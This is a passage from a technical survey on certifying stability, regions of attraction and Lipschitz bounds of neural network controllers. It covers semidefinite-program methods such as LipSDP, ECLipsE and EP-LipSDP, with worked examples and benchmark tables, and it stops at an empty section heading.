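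A range of weights applies to only one architecture. Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, bound the controller's partial derivatives instead. They look for a lower and an upper bound for each pair of measurement and actuator, and a semidefinite program checks whether the loop has a finite gain for every controller within these bounds. The controller may change over time, so learning can continue during operation.

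Separate lower and upper bounds on a controller's slope allow more controllers than a single Lipschitz constant. For the plant ẋ = −x + u with u = π(x) and π(0) = 0, the loop is stable if the slope of π stays between −10 and 0.5. A Lipschitz bound permits positive slopes as large as the negative ones, so it would have to be below 1 to guarantee stability, which would rule out strong corrective feedback.

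Jin and Lavaei keep the policy within a certified Lipschitz bound during training by penalising abrupt changes in its output and rescaling the weights when necessary. If a three-layer network has a Lipschitz bound of 16 and the certified limit is 2, halving every weight matrix is enough. They tested the approach on simulated flight formations and on frequency control in a power grid. The method requires the linear part of the plant to be stable already, so it can't certify a network that has to balance a pendulum unless another controller stabilises the pendulum first. The method also uses only the network's derivative bounds, and no other information about the network.

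### From a box to an ellipsoid

H. Yin, P. Seiler and M. Arcak published a method in 2020 that uses the trained weights directly and can handle unstable plants. For a network with two hidden layers and weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃, the method has four steps. All variables are measured from the equilibrium, so the biases cancel.

1. Choose a half-width dᵢ for each neuron in the first layer. The box is the set of states for which every first-layer input satisfies |vᵢ| ≤ dᵢ.
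2. Use interval arithmetic to find the ranges of the inputs to the second layer. Over its range, each activation satisfies a local sector bound with slopes αᵢ and βᵢ.
3. Look for a positive definite P and weights λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

   (Ax + BW₃w₂)ᵀP(Ax + BW₃w₂) − xᵀPx + 2 Σ λᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) < 0

   for every non-zero (x, w), where v₁ = W₁x and v₂ = W₂w₁.
4. Require the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 to lie inside the box. If Rᵢ is row i of W₁, the largest value of Rᵢx on the ellipsoid is √(RᵢP⁻¹Rᵢᵀ), so this must be at most dᵢ.

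The last condition is also a linear matrix inequality, because it holds exactly when the matrix with rows (dᵢ², Rᵢ) and (Rᵢᵀ, P) has no negative eigenvalue. One semidefinite program can therefore handle steps 3 and 4 together. The program minimises the trace of P because small eigenvalues of P give long axes.

Step 3 alone does not establish where a trajectory may start, because it shows that V decreases only where the local bounds hold. Take the earlier loop x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.5 tanh x with the box |x| ≤ 1. V = x²/9 decreases at every step on this box, but the ellipsoid V ≤ 1 is the larger interval |x| ≤ 3. From x = 3 the next state is 3.10, and the trajectory diverges. Step 4 prevents this by requiring the ellipsoid to fit inside the box. A trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid then satisfies the local bounds, so V decreases and the next state is also in the ellipsoid.

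### How large to make the box

A small box limits the ellipsoid directly. A large box leaves more room, but the local sectors become wider and step 3 has to cover more functions. To see both effects, add a fading disturbance x₂, such as a gust of wind, to the same loop:

x₁⁺ = 1.2x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5 tanh x₁, x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂.

In the box |x₁| ≤ d, the gain of tanh is at least tanh(d)/d, so x₁⁺ = gx₁ + 0.5x₂, where g is at most 1.2 − 0.5 tanh(d)/d. Take V = (x₁² + px₂²)/d². The ellipse V ≤ 1 then just touches the sides of the box. V decreases if p > 1/(3(1 − g²)), with g set to its largest value, so the ellipse can extend almost to |x₂| = d√(3(1 − g²)).

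| Half-width d | Smallest gain of tanh | Largest g | Limit on \|x₂\| | Area of ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.738 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.819 | 0.99 | 3.12 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.898 | 1.14 | 5.38 |
| 1.7 | 0.55 | 0.925 | 1.12 | 5.98 |
| 1.9 | 0.50 | 0.948 | 1.04 | 6.23 |
| 2.3 | 0.43 | 0.987 | 0.64 | 4.64 |
| 2.5 | 0.39 | 1.003 | none | none |

The area is largest near d = 1.9. Beyond d ≈ 2.46 there is no certificate, because g can exceed 1. Minimising the trace of P would give d ≈ 1.7 instead. The trace is the sum of 1/a² over the semi-axes a, so it depends mostly on the shortest axis, and a smaller trace doesn't always mean a larger region.

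### Saturation, delays and errors in the model

The same test can cover parts of the plant that are nonlinear or not fully known. We treat each part as another block and add its constraint to step 3.

- **A nonlinear plant.** Gravity acts on a pendulum through sin θ. Writing sin θ = θ − q puts the nonlinearity into q = θ − sin θ, which we can treat like a neuron. For |θ| ≤ 2.5 radians, q/θ lies between 0 and 0.76. The ellipsoid must then also stay within |θ| ≤ 2.5.
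- **Saturation.** If the network can command at most 60° of steering and the wheels turn at most 30°, the actuator's gain lies between 0.5 and 1. A smaller box lowers the largest possible command, and so narrows this sector too.
- **Unmodelled dynamics.** Suppose the actuator adds an unknown linear response q whose energy is at most 1% of the command's. Then Σ(0.01u² − q²) ≥ 0 up to every finite time.
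- **Delay.** The energy constraint from the earlier scalar loop with a delay carries over unchanged.

Some of these constraints have memory, so V may rise for a few steps, and showing that the trajectory stays in the box takes a different argument. Suppose the trajectory has been in the box up to time k. Then all the constraints hold up to time k, and summing the inequality gives V(k+1) ≤ V(0) ≤ 1, so the next state is in the box too. This argument requires hard IQCs, because with a soft one the trajectory could leave the box before the guarantee applies.

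The ellipsoid is now in a larger space that includes the filter states. The certified region for the plant is the slice of the ellipsoid where the filters are at rest. This assumes that the unmodelled parts also start at rest, with no energy stored in an actuator and no old signals in a delay line.

Yin, Seiler and Arcak applied the method to two networks trained by reinforcement learning, each with two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons. The first balances the nonlinear pendulum, and its analysis uses a half-width of 0.5 for every first-layer neuron. The second keeps a car in its lane at 28 metres per second on a curve with a radius of 200 metres. The car's steering saturates at 30°, and the actuator has an unknown linear error with a gain of up to 0.1. On the curve the car settles 0.29 metres from its reference line, so the ellipsoid is centred there, not at zero. The ellipsoid's four dimensions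 are the car's offset, its heading error and their rates of change.

These results and the pendulum, car and cart results below all come from simulation, and none of the studies reports a test on a physical machine. Simulated trajectories that start inside the certified regions converge, as expected. But the simulations use the same plant models as the proofs, so they can't show whether a real car's actuator error stays within the assumed 10%.

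### What non-causal multipliers add

Local sectors constrain each time step separately. The car example also used an "off-by-one" constraint, a Zames–Falb multiplier that combines a neuron's current output with its input one step earlier. *Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities* (Pauli, Gramlich and colleagues, 2021) adds the reverse combination, which pairs the previous output with the current input. This makes the multiplier non-causal, but a filter that stores past values can still implement it. The paper proves that the resulting constraint is hard, so it can be used to certify regions of attraction.

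They also searched for the best box, using the same half-width for every first-layer neuron. They used bisection to find the largest feasible half-width, then looked for the half-width that gave the smallest trace of P. A smaller trace indicates a larger region. The table gives their results for the car and its 64-neuron controller.

| Constraints on each neuron | Smallest trace | Largest feasible half-width | Unknowns | Time |
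|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static sector only | 3.842 | 0.67 | 98 | 0.88 s |
| With causal multiplier | 2.726 | 1.47 | 2,754 | 124 s |
| With non-causal multiplier | 2.696 | 1.51 | 9,442 | 2,095 s |

Most of the improvement comes from the causal multiplier. If the ellipsoid kept its shape, the drop in trace from 3.842 to 2.726 would lengthen every axis by 19%. The non-causal terms would add only another 0.6%, and they take 17 times the computing time. Yin, Seiler and Arcak had obtained a trace of 2.9 with a box of half-width 0.6. Pauli and colleagues say their causal multiplier is the same as this off-by-one constraint, so choosing a better box reduced the trace more in this example than adding the non-causal terms did.

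The result was different for a linearised pendulum controlled by a small network with two layers of five tanh neurons each. Even non-causal multipliers hardly improved on the static sector when applied to each neuron separately. Coupling the neurons within each layer, or coupling all ten, gave a much larger region. Coupling is valid here because the network has no biases and the pendulum rests at zero.

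### Plant matrices known only within intervals

A gain bound is an awkward way to describe the uncertainty in a spring whose stiffness is known to within 5%. *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) certifies loops in which every entry of the matrices A and B has its own lower and upper limit.

The inequality in step 3 is quadratic in A and B, but it is equivalent to a matrix inequality that is linear in them. If the linear version holds for every combination in which each entry of A and B is at its lower or upper limit, it holds for all permitted matrices. With n states and m inputs, there can be 2^(n(n+m)) such combinations, which is 64 for a plant with two states and one input and 2⁹⁶ for one with eight states and four inputs.

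To avoid this list, Zhang and Xu bound the effect of each uncertain entry. An error f in one entry adds a term of the form 2fab to the inequality, where a and b are linear in the variables. If |f| ≤ r, this term is at most γr²a² + b²/γ for any γ > 0. The solver can choose the values of γ, and a single matrix inequality then covers every combination. Zhang and Xu give three versions of this test, the fastest of which has the fewest unknowns, and prove that if one succeeds, so do the others.

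The tests used one to four carts connected by springs and dampers, all with coefficients known to within 5%. The controllers had two layers of 8 or 16 tanh neurons.

| Carts | Time, all combinations | Time, fastest single test | Volume, all combinations | Volume, single test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.103 s | 0.098 s | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 2.153 s | 0.142 s | 288.9 | 288.2 |
| 3 | 673.4 s | 0.169 s | 2,051 | 2,036 |
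| 4 | over 3 hours | 0.320 s | – | 22,473 |

The single test loses less than 1% of the volume wherever a comparison is possible. (Volumes in different rows aren't comparable, because each cart adds two dimensions.) For a pendulum between 0.49 and 0.51 metres long, with a 64-neuron controller, the areas are 1.560 and 1.561.

Both tests cover more plants than the physical problem contains. The pendulum's length affects several entries of A and B at once, but the intervals let these entries vary independently. Because the same P works for all the matrices, the proof also covers plants whose matrices change from one step to the next.

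### Certifying an unknown plant from data

Sometimes there is no model, only a recording of the plant's states and inputs. Suppose the recording has T steps. Put the states before each step into the columns of X₋, the states after each step into X₊, and the inputs into U₋. Without noise,

X₊ = AX₋ + BU₋.

*Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Coulson and Xu, 2026) substitutes this equation into the stability test, so that A and B no longer appear. The method needs T = n + m steps of data, and the matrix that stacks X₋ on U₋ must be invertible. For a pendulum with two states and one input, three steps are enough.

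Without noise, the same data also determine A and B exactly, and the new test is equivalent to the one with a known model. The new test has an advantage when the data are noisy, because many plants then fit the recording. Zhang and colleagues assume a bound on the total energy of the noise and derive a matrix inequality that proves stability for every plant consistent with the data and this bound.

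Both versions were tested on a linearised pendulum with a 64-neuron controller. The certified area was 1.7601 without noise and 1.4165 with it, about a fifth smaller. The noise was very small. For each of the two states, the squared errors over all three steps added up to less than 5·10⁻⁷, so no single error could exceed about 0.0007 radians or radians per second.

The data also have to be informative. If the controller were linear, with u = Kx, then U₋ would equal KX₋, and the stacked matrix could not be invertible. A tanh network is almost linear near its equilibrium, so it is hard to separate the effect of A from that of B using a recording of the loop near rest. Zhang and colleagues note that a separate experiment with well-chosen inputs avoids this problem, and they leave weaker data conditions for future work.

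All these tests assume that measurements arrive at fixed intervals. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) covers loops where measurements arrive irregularly, and reports that few earlier results gave regions of attraction for this case.

### Implicit controllers and hard limits

A well-posed implicit network can control a plant in the same way. Calafiore and El Ghaoui give matrix inequalities that prove exponential convergence or bound a running cost for such controllers. When the cost at each step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu and later steps are discounted, their certificate bounds the total cost from a starting state x₀ by x₀ᵀPx₀.

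These certificates use global sector bounds, so they hold for every starting state. With an unstable plant and a limited actuator, no such certificate can exist. One of their examples is

x⁺ = 1.5x + u, |u| ≤ 1.

If x > 2, even the strongest correction makes the next state 1.5x − 1, which is greater than x. The controller u = −sat(1.5x), where sat limits its argument to between −1 and 1, returns every state with |x| < 2 to the origin, so its region of attraction is as large as possible.

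Whether a local test finds this region depends on how we write the controller. For |x| ≤ d with d > 2/3, the gain of the saturation is at least 1/(1.5d). The factor by which x changes is then between 0 and 1.5 − 1/d, which is less than 1 for every d < 2, so the test finds the whole region. But the same controller is also a network with two ReLUs,

u = 1 − ReLU(1.5x + 1) + ReLU(1.5x − 1).

If each ReLU has its own local sector, the test must cover the case where the first has its smallest gain and the second has its largest, which never happens. The factor can then reach 3 − 2/d, and the test can't certify anything beyond |x| < 1.

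Calafiore and El Ghaoui use this plant to show that a network can outperform linear control. If x starts at random between −1 and 1, the sum of x² over all time averages 0.361 with the two-ReLU controller. They prove that no linear controller that respects the limit for all these starting states can get below 0.417, even with internal memory. Such a controller's first command must be an affine function of x with a slope of at most 1 in size, whereas the network can use a slope of 1.5 near zero and saturate further out.

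## Computing certificates for large networks

The matrix in LipSDP has a row for every input and every hidden neuron, so a network with n hidden layers of m neurons gives about nm rows and, with one weight per neuron, about nm unknowns. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) estimates that the work for an interior-point solver, the standard type, grows as n⁴m⁴, so doubling the depth multiplies it by 16. By this estimate the growth is polynomial in depth, although Xu and Sivaranjani later called it exponential. On their laptop, with 80 neurons per layer, LipSDP took 11 seconds for 5 layers, 44 seconds for 10 and 303 seconds for 20, and didn't finish 30 layers in 15 minutes.

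Solvers often run out of memory before they run out of time. In *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried LipSDP on a small convolutional network for MNIST, which gives a matrix with 4,021 rows. The solver ran out of memory on a server with 528 GB. A network whose matrix had 1,041 rows needed only 170 MB.

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* already offered two ways to handle larger networks. The first uses a single weight per layer, which reduces the number of unknowns but leaves the matrix as large as before. The second cuts the network into blocks and multiplies their bounds, which partly reverts to the norm product. Later methods keep more of the original program. They all solve LipSDP or approximate it from above, so none can prove a smaller Lipschitz bound than the full program.

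### Splitting the matrix along the layers

The LipSDP matrix is block-tridiagonal, so most of it is zero. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues exploit this pattern, known as chordal sparsity, in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). For two hidden layers, the full matrix has no negative eigenvalue exactly when some symmetric matrix S makes the same true of two smaller matrices. The first has the rows

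(L²I, −W₁ᵀΛ₁)
(−Λ₁W₁, S),

and the second has the rows

(2Λ₁ − S, −W₂ᵀΛ₂)
(−Λ₂W₂, 2Λ₂ − W₃ᵀW₃).

If the two smaller constraints hold, so does the full one, because their matrices, placed in the proper positions, add up to the full matrix. Conversely, if the full constraint holds, S = Λ₁W₁W₁ᵀΛ₁/L² always satisfies both smaller ones.

The split loses no accuracy, but S isn't diagonal. Each shared layer of m neurons adds m(m+1)/2 unknowns, or 1,275 for 50 neurons, and the solver still has to handle all the small conditions together, so memory still grows with depth. According to Wang, Hu and colleagues, chordal methods still can't handle practical networks for the image datasets CIFAR10 or ImageNet. The chordal version also allowed multipliers with a band of off-diagonal entries, which repeats the coupling error in the first LipSDP paper. Xu and Sivaranjani point out that only the version with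 diagonal multipliers is valid.

For networks that sort their activations, the matrix splits into separate blocks more easily, without needing S, because the constraint has no term that multiplies an input by an output. In *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024), the condition for layer i is that Tᵢ₋₁ − WᵢᵀTᵢWᵢ has no negative eigenvalue, where Tᵢ contains the layer's weights λ and γ. Only the matrices T link neighbouring layers.

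### One small program per layer

The formula for S suggests eliminating the layers one at a time. Divide the LipSDP matrix by L², so that its top-left block becomes I, and absorb the factor into the weights Λ. Then set M₀ = I and compute

M_k = 2Λ_k − Λ_k W_k M_{k−1}⁻¹ W_kᵀ Λ_k

for each hidden layer k. If every M_k is positive definite, then L² can be the largest eigenvalue of WM⁻¹Wᵀ, where W is the output layer's weight matrix and M is the last M_k. As in ECLipsE-Gen-Local, the change δw_k in layer k's outputs satisfies δw_kᵀM_kδw_k ≤ |δd|².

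For given weights Λ, this recursion is exactly equivalent to the large matrix inequality. What ECLipsE gives up is choosing all the weights together. It picks Λ_k by looking one layer ahead, for the largest c such that

M_k − cW_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} ⪰ 0.

The input of the next layer then changes by at most |δd|/√c, so each step finds the best Lipschitz bound up to that point, given the earlier choices. A Schur complement turns each step into a semidefinite program with m + 1 unknowns and 2m rows. The total computation grows as nm⁴, so it is linear in the depth n.

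ECLipsE-Fast avoids the solver altogether by setting

Λ_k = I / ‖W_k M_{k−1}⁻¹ W_kᵀ‖,

and its work grows as nm³. The table shows Xu and Sivaranjani's results for two random ReLU networks.

| Method | 20 layers of 80: bound | Time | 100 layers of 100: bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 4.023 | – | 95.26 | – |
| LipSDP, one weight per neuron | 3.077 | 303 s | – | over 15 min |
| ECLipsE | 3.078 | 28 s | 57.73 | 189 s |
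| LipSDP, one weight per layer | 3.531 | 125 s | – | over 15 min |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 3.544 | 0.05 s | 74.57 | 0.19 s |

Choosing the weights one layer at a time loosens the bound almost not at all in the 20-layer network. ECLipsE-Fast achieves only about half of LipSDP's improvement over the norm product, mostly because it has only one weight per layer. On networks with 100 layers, ECLipsE-Fast was still faster and gave tighter bounds than one-weight-per-layer LipSDP applied to blocks.

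Width remains a problem for ECLipsE. On networks with 50 layers, it failed to finish within 30 minutes once the width reached 300. ECLipsE-Fast took 15.6 seconds at a width of 1,000.

### Bounds from formulas

ECLipsE-Fast chooses Λ_k without using the next layer's weights, which can make its bound looser than LipSDP's. For the earlier network ReLU(d + b₁) − ReLU(d + b₂), the norm product is 2 and the LipSDP bound is 1. The matrix W₁W₁ᵀ is the 2×2 matrix of ones, which has norm 2, so ECLipsE-Fast sets Λ₁ = I/2 and gets L = √2.

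Multiplying this choice by a factor c between 0 and 2 gives M₁ the eigenvalue c in the direction of the output weights (1, −1). The bound becomes √(2/c), which approaches the LipSDP value of 1 as c approaches 2. The best factor depends on the next layer. If the output weights were (1, 1) instead, the relevant eigenvalue would be c − c²/2 and the best choice would be c = 1.

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* derives a family of bounds from different choices of Λ_k, which can be any diagonal matrix that keeps M_k positive definite. We write Γ for W_kM_{k−1}⁻¹W_kᵀ.

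- **ECLipsE-SN** multiplies the ECLipsE-Fast choice by c.
- **ECLipsE-GC** gives neuron i the weight c/Σⱼ|Γᵢⱼ|. It needs only sums along the rows of Γ, not a spectral norm, and the weights can differ between neurons.
- **ECLipsE-GCS** rescales Γ before taking the sums.
- **ECLipsE-Shift** treats the diagonal of Γ separately and uses a norm only for the rest.

The norm product is another point in the same feasible set, with Λ_k equal to I divided by the product of the squared norms of all layers up to k.

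None of these formulas is best for every network. On an MNIST network with three layers of 100 neurons, ECLipsE-Shift lowered the ECLipsE-Fast bound from 18.79 to 17.32. On a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, ECLipsE-GC lowered it from 74.57 to 67.64, while ECLipsE-GCS raised it to 91.33. The best value of c also varies, since c = 1.3 lowered the ECLipsE-SN bounds on the MNIST networks but raised them on the random ones. Every bound is valid and quick to compute, so a practical approach is to try several formulas and values of c and keep the smallest result.

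### An eigenvalue problem instead of a matrix condition

The method of Wang, Hu and colleagues, EP-LipSDP, keeps all the weights free and changes the type of optimisation. Instead of requiring a matrix C to have no positive eigenvalue, it adds a penalty for positive eigenvalues to the cost:

minimise ζ + ρ·max(0, λ_max(C)),

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue, C depends linearly on ζ and the other unknowns, and the Lipschitz bound is ζ/2.

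The penalty weight ρ has to be large enough. For example, the smallest ζ ≥ 1 is 1. Minimising ζ + ρ·max(0, 1 − ζ) over ζ ≥ 0 instead also gives 1 for any ρ ≥ 1, but for ρ = 0.5 it gives 0.5, which is too small. To find a sufficient ρ for LipSDP, Wang, Hu and colleagues add the already implied constraints that no neuron's output changes by more than the norm of its row of weights allows. For one hidden layer, these give ρ = 2 + Σ‖Wᵢ‖², where Wᵢ is row i of the first weight matrix. They prove that the penalised problem then has the same optimum as LipSDP. Every objective value reached during the minimisation is therefore a valid bound, provided that λ_max is exact.

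Gradient methods can solve this problem on a graphics processor. They never factor the matrix, and the Lanczos algorithm estimates its largest eigenvalue using only matrix-vector products. This estimate can be too low, so LipDiff, a program that takes this approach, also computes the exact eigenvalue. Gradient methods converge less reliably than an interior-point solver.

The table shows bounds on the score of a single label for a network with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and for two convolutional networks.

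| Network | Rows | Norm product | LipSDP | LipDiff | Time for LipDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1,041 | 9.31 | 4.82 | 4.90 | 29 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,021 | 24.79 | out of memory | 14.76 | 179 s |
| CIFAR10, convolutional | 22,529 | 35.45 | out of memory | 14.82 | 46 min |

The CIFAR10 run used 60 GB of memory. These runs started from weights that reproduce the norm product, so their bounds could not be worse than that product. When the CIFAR10 run started from random weights instead, the bound was still 1,732 at the end.

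Xu and Sivaranjani got much worse results from LipDiff on deep random networks. Its bound was 156 times the norm product with 30 layers of 80 neurons, and over two million times with 50 layers of 40 neurons. A run that starts at the norm product and keeps its best value can't return a bound above the norm product, so these runs presumably did not do both. Depth also makes the problem harder numerically because ρ contains products of the layers' squared norms. Even a tiny positive eigenvalue can then add a great deal to the bound.

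### Large networks in a feedback loop

A fast Lipschitz bound can certify a feedback loop through the small-gain theorem, but it reduces the whole network to one number. For example, in the loop x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.8φ(x), the small-gain test uses only the bound |φ(x)| ≤ |x|. This bound permits φ(x) = −x, which would give x⁺ = 1.3x, so the test fails although the loop is stable.

In September 2026 Wang, Seiler and colleagues published a method between this test and the full SDP. Let ξ contain everything that enters the network or drives the plant (the plant and filter states, the outputs of other uncertain components, and the disturbance), and let w be the outputs of the network's last layer. The plant's part of the full inequality involves only ξ and w. They therefore introduce a quadratic form

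s = δξᵀY₁δξ + 2δξᵀY₃δw + δwᵀY₂δw

and require two things:

1. **Plant condition.** The plant's part of the inequality is less than s for all non-zero (δξ, δw).
2. **Network condition.** The sum of s and the activation constraints is negative for all non-zero changes in ξ and the activations.

Adding the two conditions gives back the full inequality. Conversely, whenever the full inequality holds, suitable matrices Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ exist. The small-gain test is the special case s = |δw|²/L² − |δξ|². With a non-zero Y₃, s can encode how the signs of the network's inputs and outputs are related, which is the information missing in the scalar loop.

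The network condition is still as large as LipSDP, so the method solves it approximately:

1. Fix Y₁ and use a scalable Lipschitz method to choose the activation weights for every layer except the last.
2. Eliminate those layers one by one, as in ECLipsE. Solve what remains for the last layer's weights, Y₂, Y₃ and the storage matrix P.
3. If this doesn't give a certificate, hold the other choices fixed and solve for Y₁ and P. Then return to the first step with the new Y₁, for at most ten rounds.

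The sizes of these programs depend on the plant and the widths of the last two layers, but not on depth. If the search ends without a certificate, the result is "unknown", because the full SDP might still have found one.

Tests of the method ran on a laptop with 16 GB of memory and used networks with 50 neurons per layer. The first plant has one state and an additional uncertain component described by two IQCs. The table gives upper bounds on its incremental ℓ2 gain.

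| Method | 60 layers | 80 layers | 100 layers | 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SDP | 6.41 | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory |
| New method with EP-LipSDP | 6.46 | 6.49 | 6.49 | out of memory |
| New method with ECLipsE | 6.55 | 6.67 | 6.74 | over 1 hour |
| New method with ECLipsE-GC | 7.03 | 7.25 | 7.88 | 6.92 |
| Small gain with EP-LipSDP | 7.14 | 7.28 | 7.35 | out of memory |
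| Small gain with ECLipsE-GC | 8.11 | 8.46 | 9.47 | 7.61 |

Each depth is a different network, so a lower number further right doesn't mean that depth helps. A chordal version of the full SDP gave the same bounds and ran out of memory at the same depth. At 60 layers, where a comparison is possible, the new method's bound with EP-LipSDP was within 1% of the full SDP's, while the best small-gain bound was 11% higher. At 5,000 layers only the closed-form variants finished, and their best bound was 6.92.

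The small-gain test is more conservative for a plant with five states. At 60 layers, the full SDP gives 7.68, while the new method gives 7.75 and small gain gives 9.20, both using EP-LipSDP. At 100 layers, the new method gives 8.75 even with the less precise ECLipsE-GC, compared with 9.72 for small gain with EP-LipSDP. For this plant, keeping the coupling between the network and the plant improves the result more than computing a precise Lipschitz constant.

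The full SDP failed here at 80 layers, or 4,000 neurons, almost the same size at which it failed in 2024 on the 528 GB server, which had 33 times as much memory. The limit evidently depends on how the software sets up the problem as well as on the hardware.

### Spacecraft docking

The docking test uses a standard model of a 12-kilogram spacecraft approaching another in orbit. A linear controller produces most of the thrust command, and a tanh network with layer sizes 4-256-256-2 adds a correction. The thrust in each of the two channels may differ from the command by up to 5%. The certificate bounds the gain from a disturbance in the thrust to the relative position and velocity.

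The full SDP bounds the gain at 1.15. The new method gives bounds of 1.23 with EP-LipSDP, 1.38 with ECLipsE and between 1.45 and 1.48 with the closed-form variants. The small-gain bounds range from 1.79 to 2.10. With only 514 neurons, the network is small enough for the full SDP, so the example tests the tightness of the new method more than its scalability. Wang, Seiler and colleagues took the motion model from a public benchmark but built the controller themselves, so the bounds don't apply to the benchmark's own controller.

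### Convolution and attention

The network with 5,000 layers of 50 neurons has the most neurons of these networks, 250,000, but only about 12.5 million weights. The network with 50 layers of 1,000 neurons has almost 50 million. Both are artificial networks used to test speed. Most results for networks that do a real task are for image classifiers with convolutional layers.

A convolution is a linear map whose matrix is large and mostly zero, so LipSDP applies to it without new theory. But the optimization problem becomes large, because every channel has a neuron at every position in the image. LipDiff bounded the CIFAR10 network above, which has 1.3 million parameters, in one piece. To apply LipDiff to AlexNet, a 2012 ImageNet classifier, Wang, Hu and colleagues had to split it into sub-networks and multiply the sub-networks' bounds. The resulting bound was 73% below the norm product.

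Other researchers have developed semidefinite programs specifically for one- and two-dimensional convolutions. According to *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024), these programs make deeper networks tractable but don't help with wide layers.

An attention layer, the main component of transformers, replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, where the weights come from a softmax of products between tokens. Because the layer multiplies its inputs together, it doesn't fit the form of a linear box with activations around it. It also has no global Lipschitz constant. For example, take three tokens with scalar values x, t and −t, and let the first token's output be their average with weights proportional to exp(x·x), exp(x·t) and exp(−x·t). At x = 0 the three weights are equal, and the derivative of the output with respect to x is (1 + 2t²)/3, which is 67 for t = 10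 and 6,667 for t = 100.

Attention therefore has a Lipschitz bound only if we restrict the inputs or change the layer. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) uses a known bound for inputs inside a ball and argues that the restriction matters little in practice, because a transformer has only finitely many possible inputs. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) divides the dot products by the token dimension d instead of √d, which makes attention 1-Lipschitz for inputs of norm 1, and then combines the layer bounds into one for the whole transformer. The 2026 survey by Luo and colleagues also covers bounds for modified forms of attention.

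These bounds come from direct estimates of each layer, not from semidefinite programs (SDPs). It isn't clear that anyone has derived an SDP-based bound for standard attention. Such a bound would need quadratic constraints for the products between tokens, and those constraints could hold only on a bounded set of inputs.

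## Training networks that carry a certificate

All the tests so far take the weights as given. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it often produces weights for which no good bound exists. On MNIST images reduced to 14×14 pixels, Pauli and colleagues trained a network with 50 tanh neurons to 96.65% accuracy and got a Lipschitz bound of 96.6. When they included the bound in the training objective, they got a much less sensitive network, with a bound of 8.74 and almost the same accuracy, 96.45%.

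### Why the problem stops being convex

With fixed weights, LipSDP is a convex problem. To see what changes when the weights are also unknown, take f(d) = w₂φ(w₁d), where φ has slopes in [0, 1]. To prove L = 1, LipSDP needs a λ for which the matrix with rows (1, −λw₁) and (−λw₁, 2λ − w₂²) has no negative eigenvalue. This amounts to

w₂² + λ²w₁² ≤ 2λ.

A λ that satisfies the inequality exists if and only if |w₁w₂| ≤ 1. The pairs (4, 1/4) and (1/4, 4) both satisfy this condition, but their midpoint (2.125, 2.125) has a product of about 4.5. The set of certifiable weights is therefore not convex, so a semidefinite program can't search over the weights and λ together.

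If we fix λ, the inequality describes an ellipse, which is convex. But λ = 1 gives the disc w₁² + w₂² ≤ 2, which leaves out the point (4, 1/4). Fixing the multipliers makes the problem tractable but excludes some good networks.

### Alternating between training and an SDP

Pauli and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which keeps two copies of the weights. One copy, W, fits the data, and the other, W̄, satisfies the LMI.

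1. Train a network in the usual way, run LipSDP on it, and fix the multipliers at the values it returns.
2. Update W by gradient descent on the training loss plus a penalty on the distance between W and W̄.
3. Solve an SDP for the W̄ and L² that minimise a multiple of L² plus the same penalty, subject to the LMI.
4. Adjust the terms that pull the two copies together, and return to step 2.

We fix L in step 3 to enforce a chosen bound. The certificate then covers W̄ at every iteration, but it covers W only once the two copies match, so W̄ is the network to use. The method also requires a lower slope bound of 0, because any positive value makes the constraint non-convex in the weights again.

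The MNIST run took 2,566 seconds, about 45 times as long as ordinary training. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, took 57 seconds and gave a similar bound of 9.49, but accuracy dropped to 90.58%.

*Neural network training under semidefinite constraints* (2022) describes an alternative that takes less computation because it doesn't solve an SDP in every round. It adds a logarithmic barrier to the loss, a term that grows without limit as the weights approach the edge of the certified set. If gradient descent starts inside the set and takes small enough steps, it stays inside.

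Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, let the SDP step choose the multipliers too. Their method, Lip-Loop, changes variables so that the LMI is convex in all the unknowns. The non-convexity moves into the equation that links the new variables to the actual weights, so ADMM may still miss the best solution. They compared the methods on MNIST:

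| Training method | Accuracy | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.5% | 140.6 |
| Weight decay | 90.4% | 15.3 |
| ADMM with fixed multipliers | 96.3% | 13.2 |
| Logarithmic barrier | 97.2% | 16.9 |
| Lip-Loop | 97.1% | 9.8 |

For larger networks, Abdeen and colleagues offer a second method, RS-LMI, which penalises each layer's norm separately. It trained a CIFAR-10 network to 83.1% accuracy in 18 minutes using 0.24 GB of memory, with a stated Lipschitz bound of 13.58. This bound is not a certificate in the sense used here, because RS-LMI measures how much a layer stretches vectors in a random low-dimensional subspace, which can never exceed the layer's true norm and is usually smaller. Abdeen and colleagues say that the bound holds "with high probability". Confirming it would require computing the full norms after training.

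### Projecting the weights after each update

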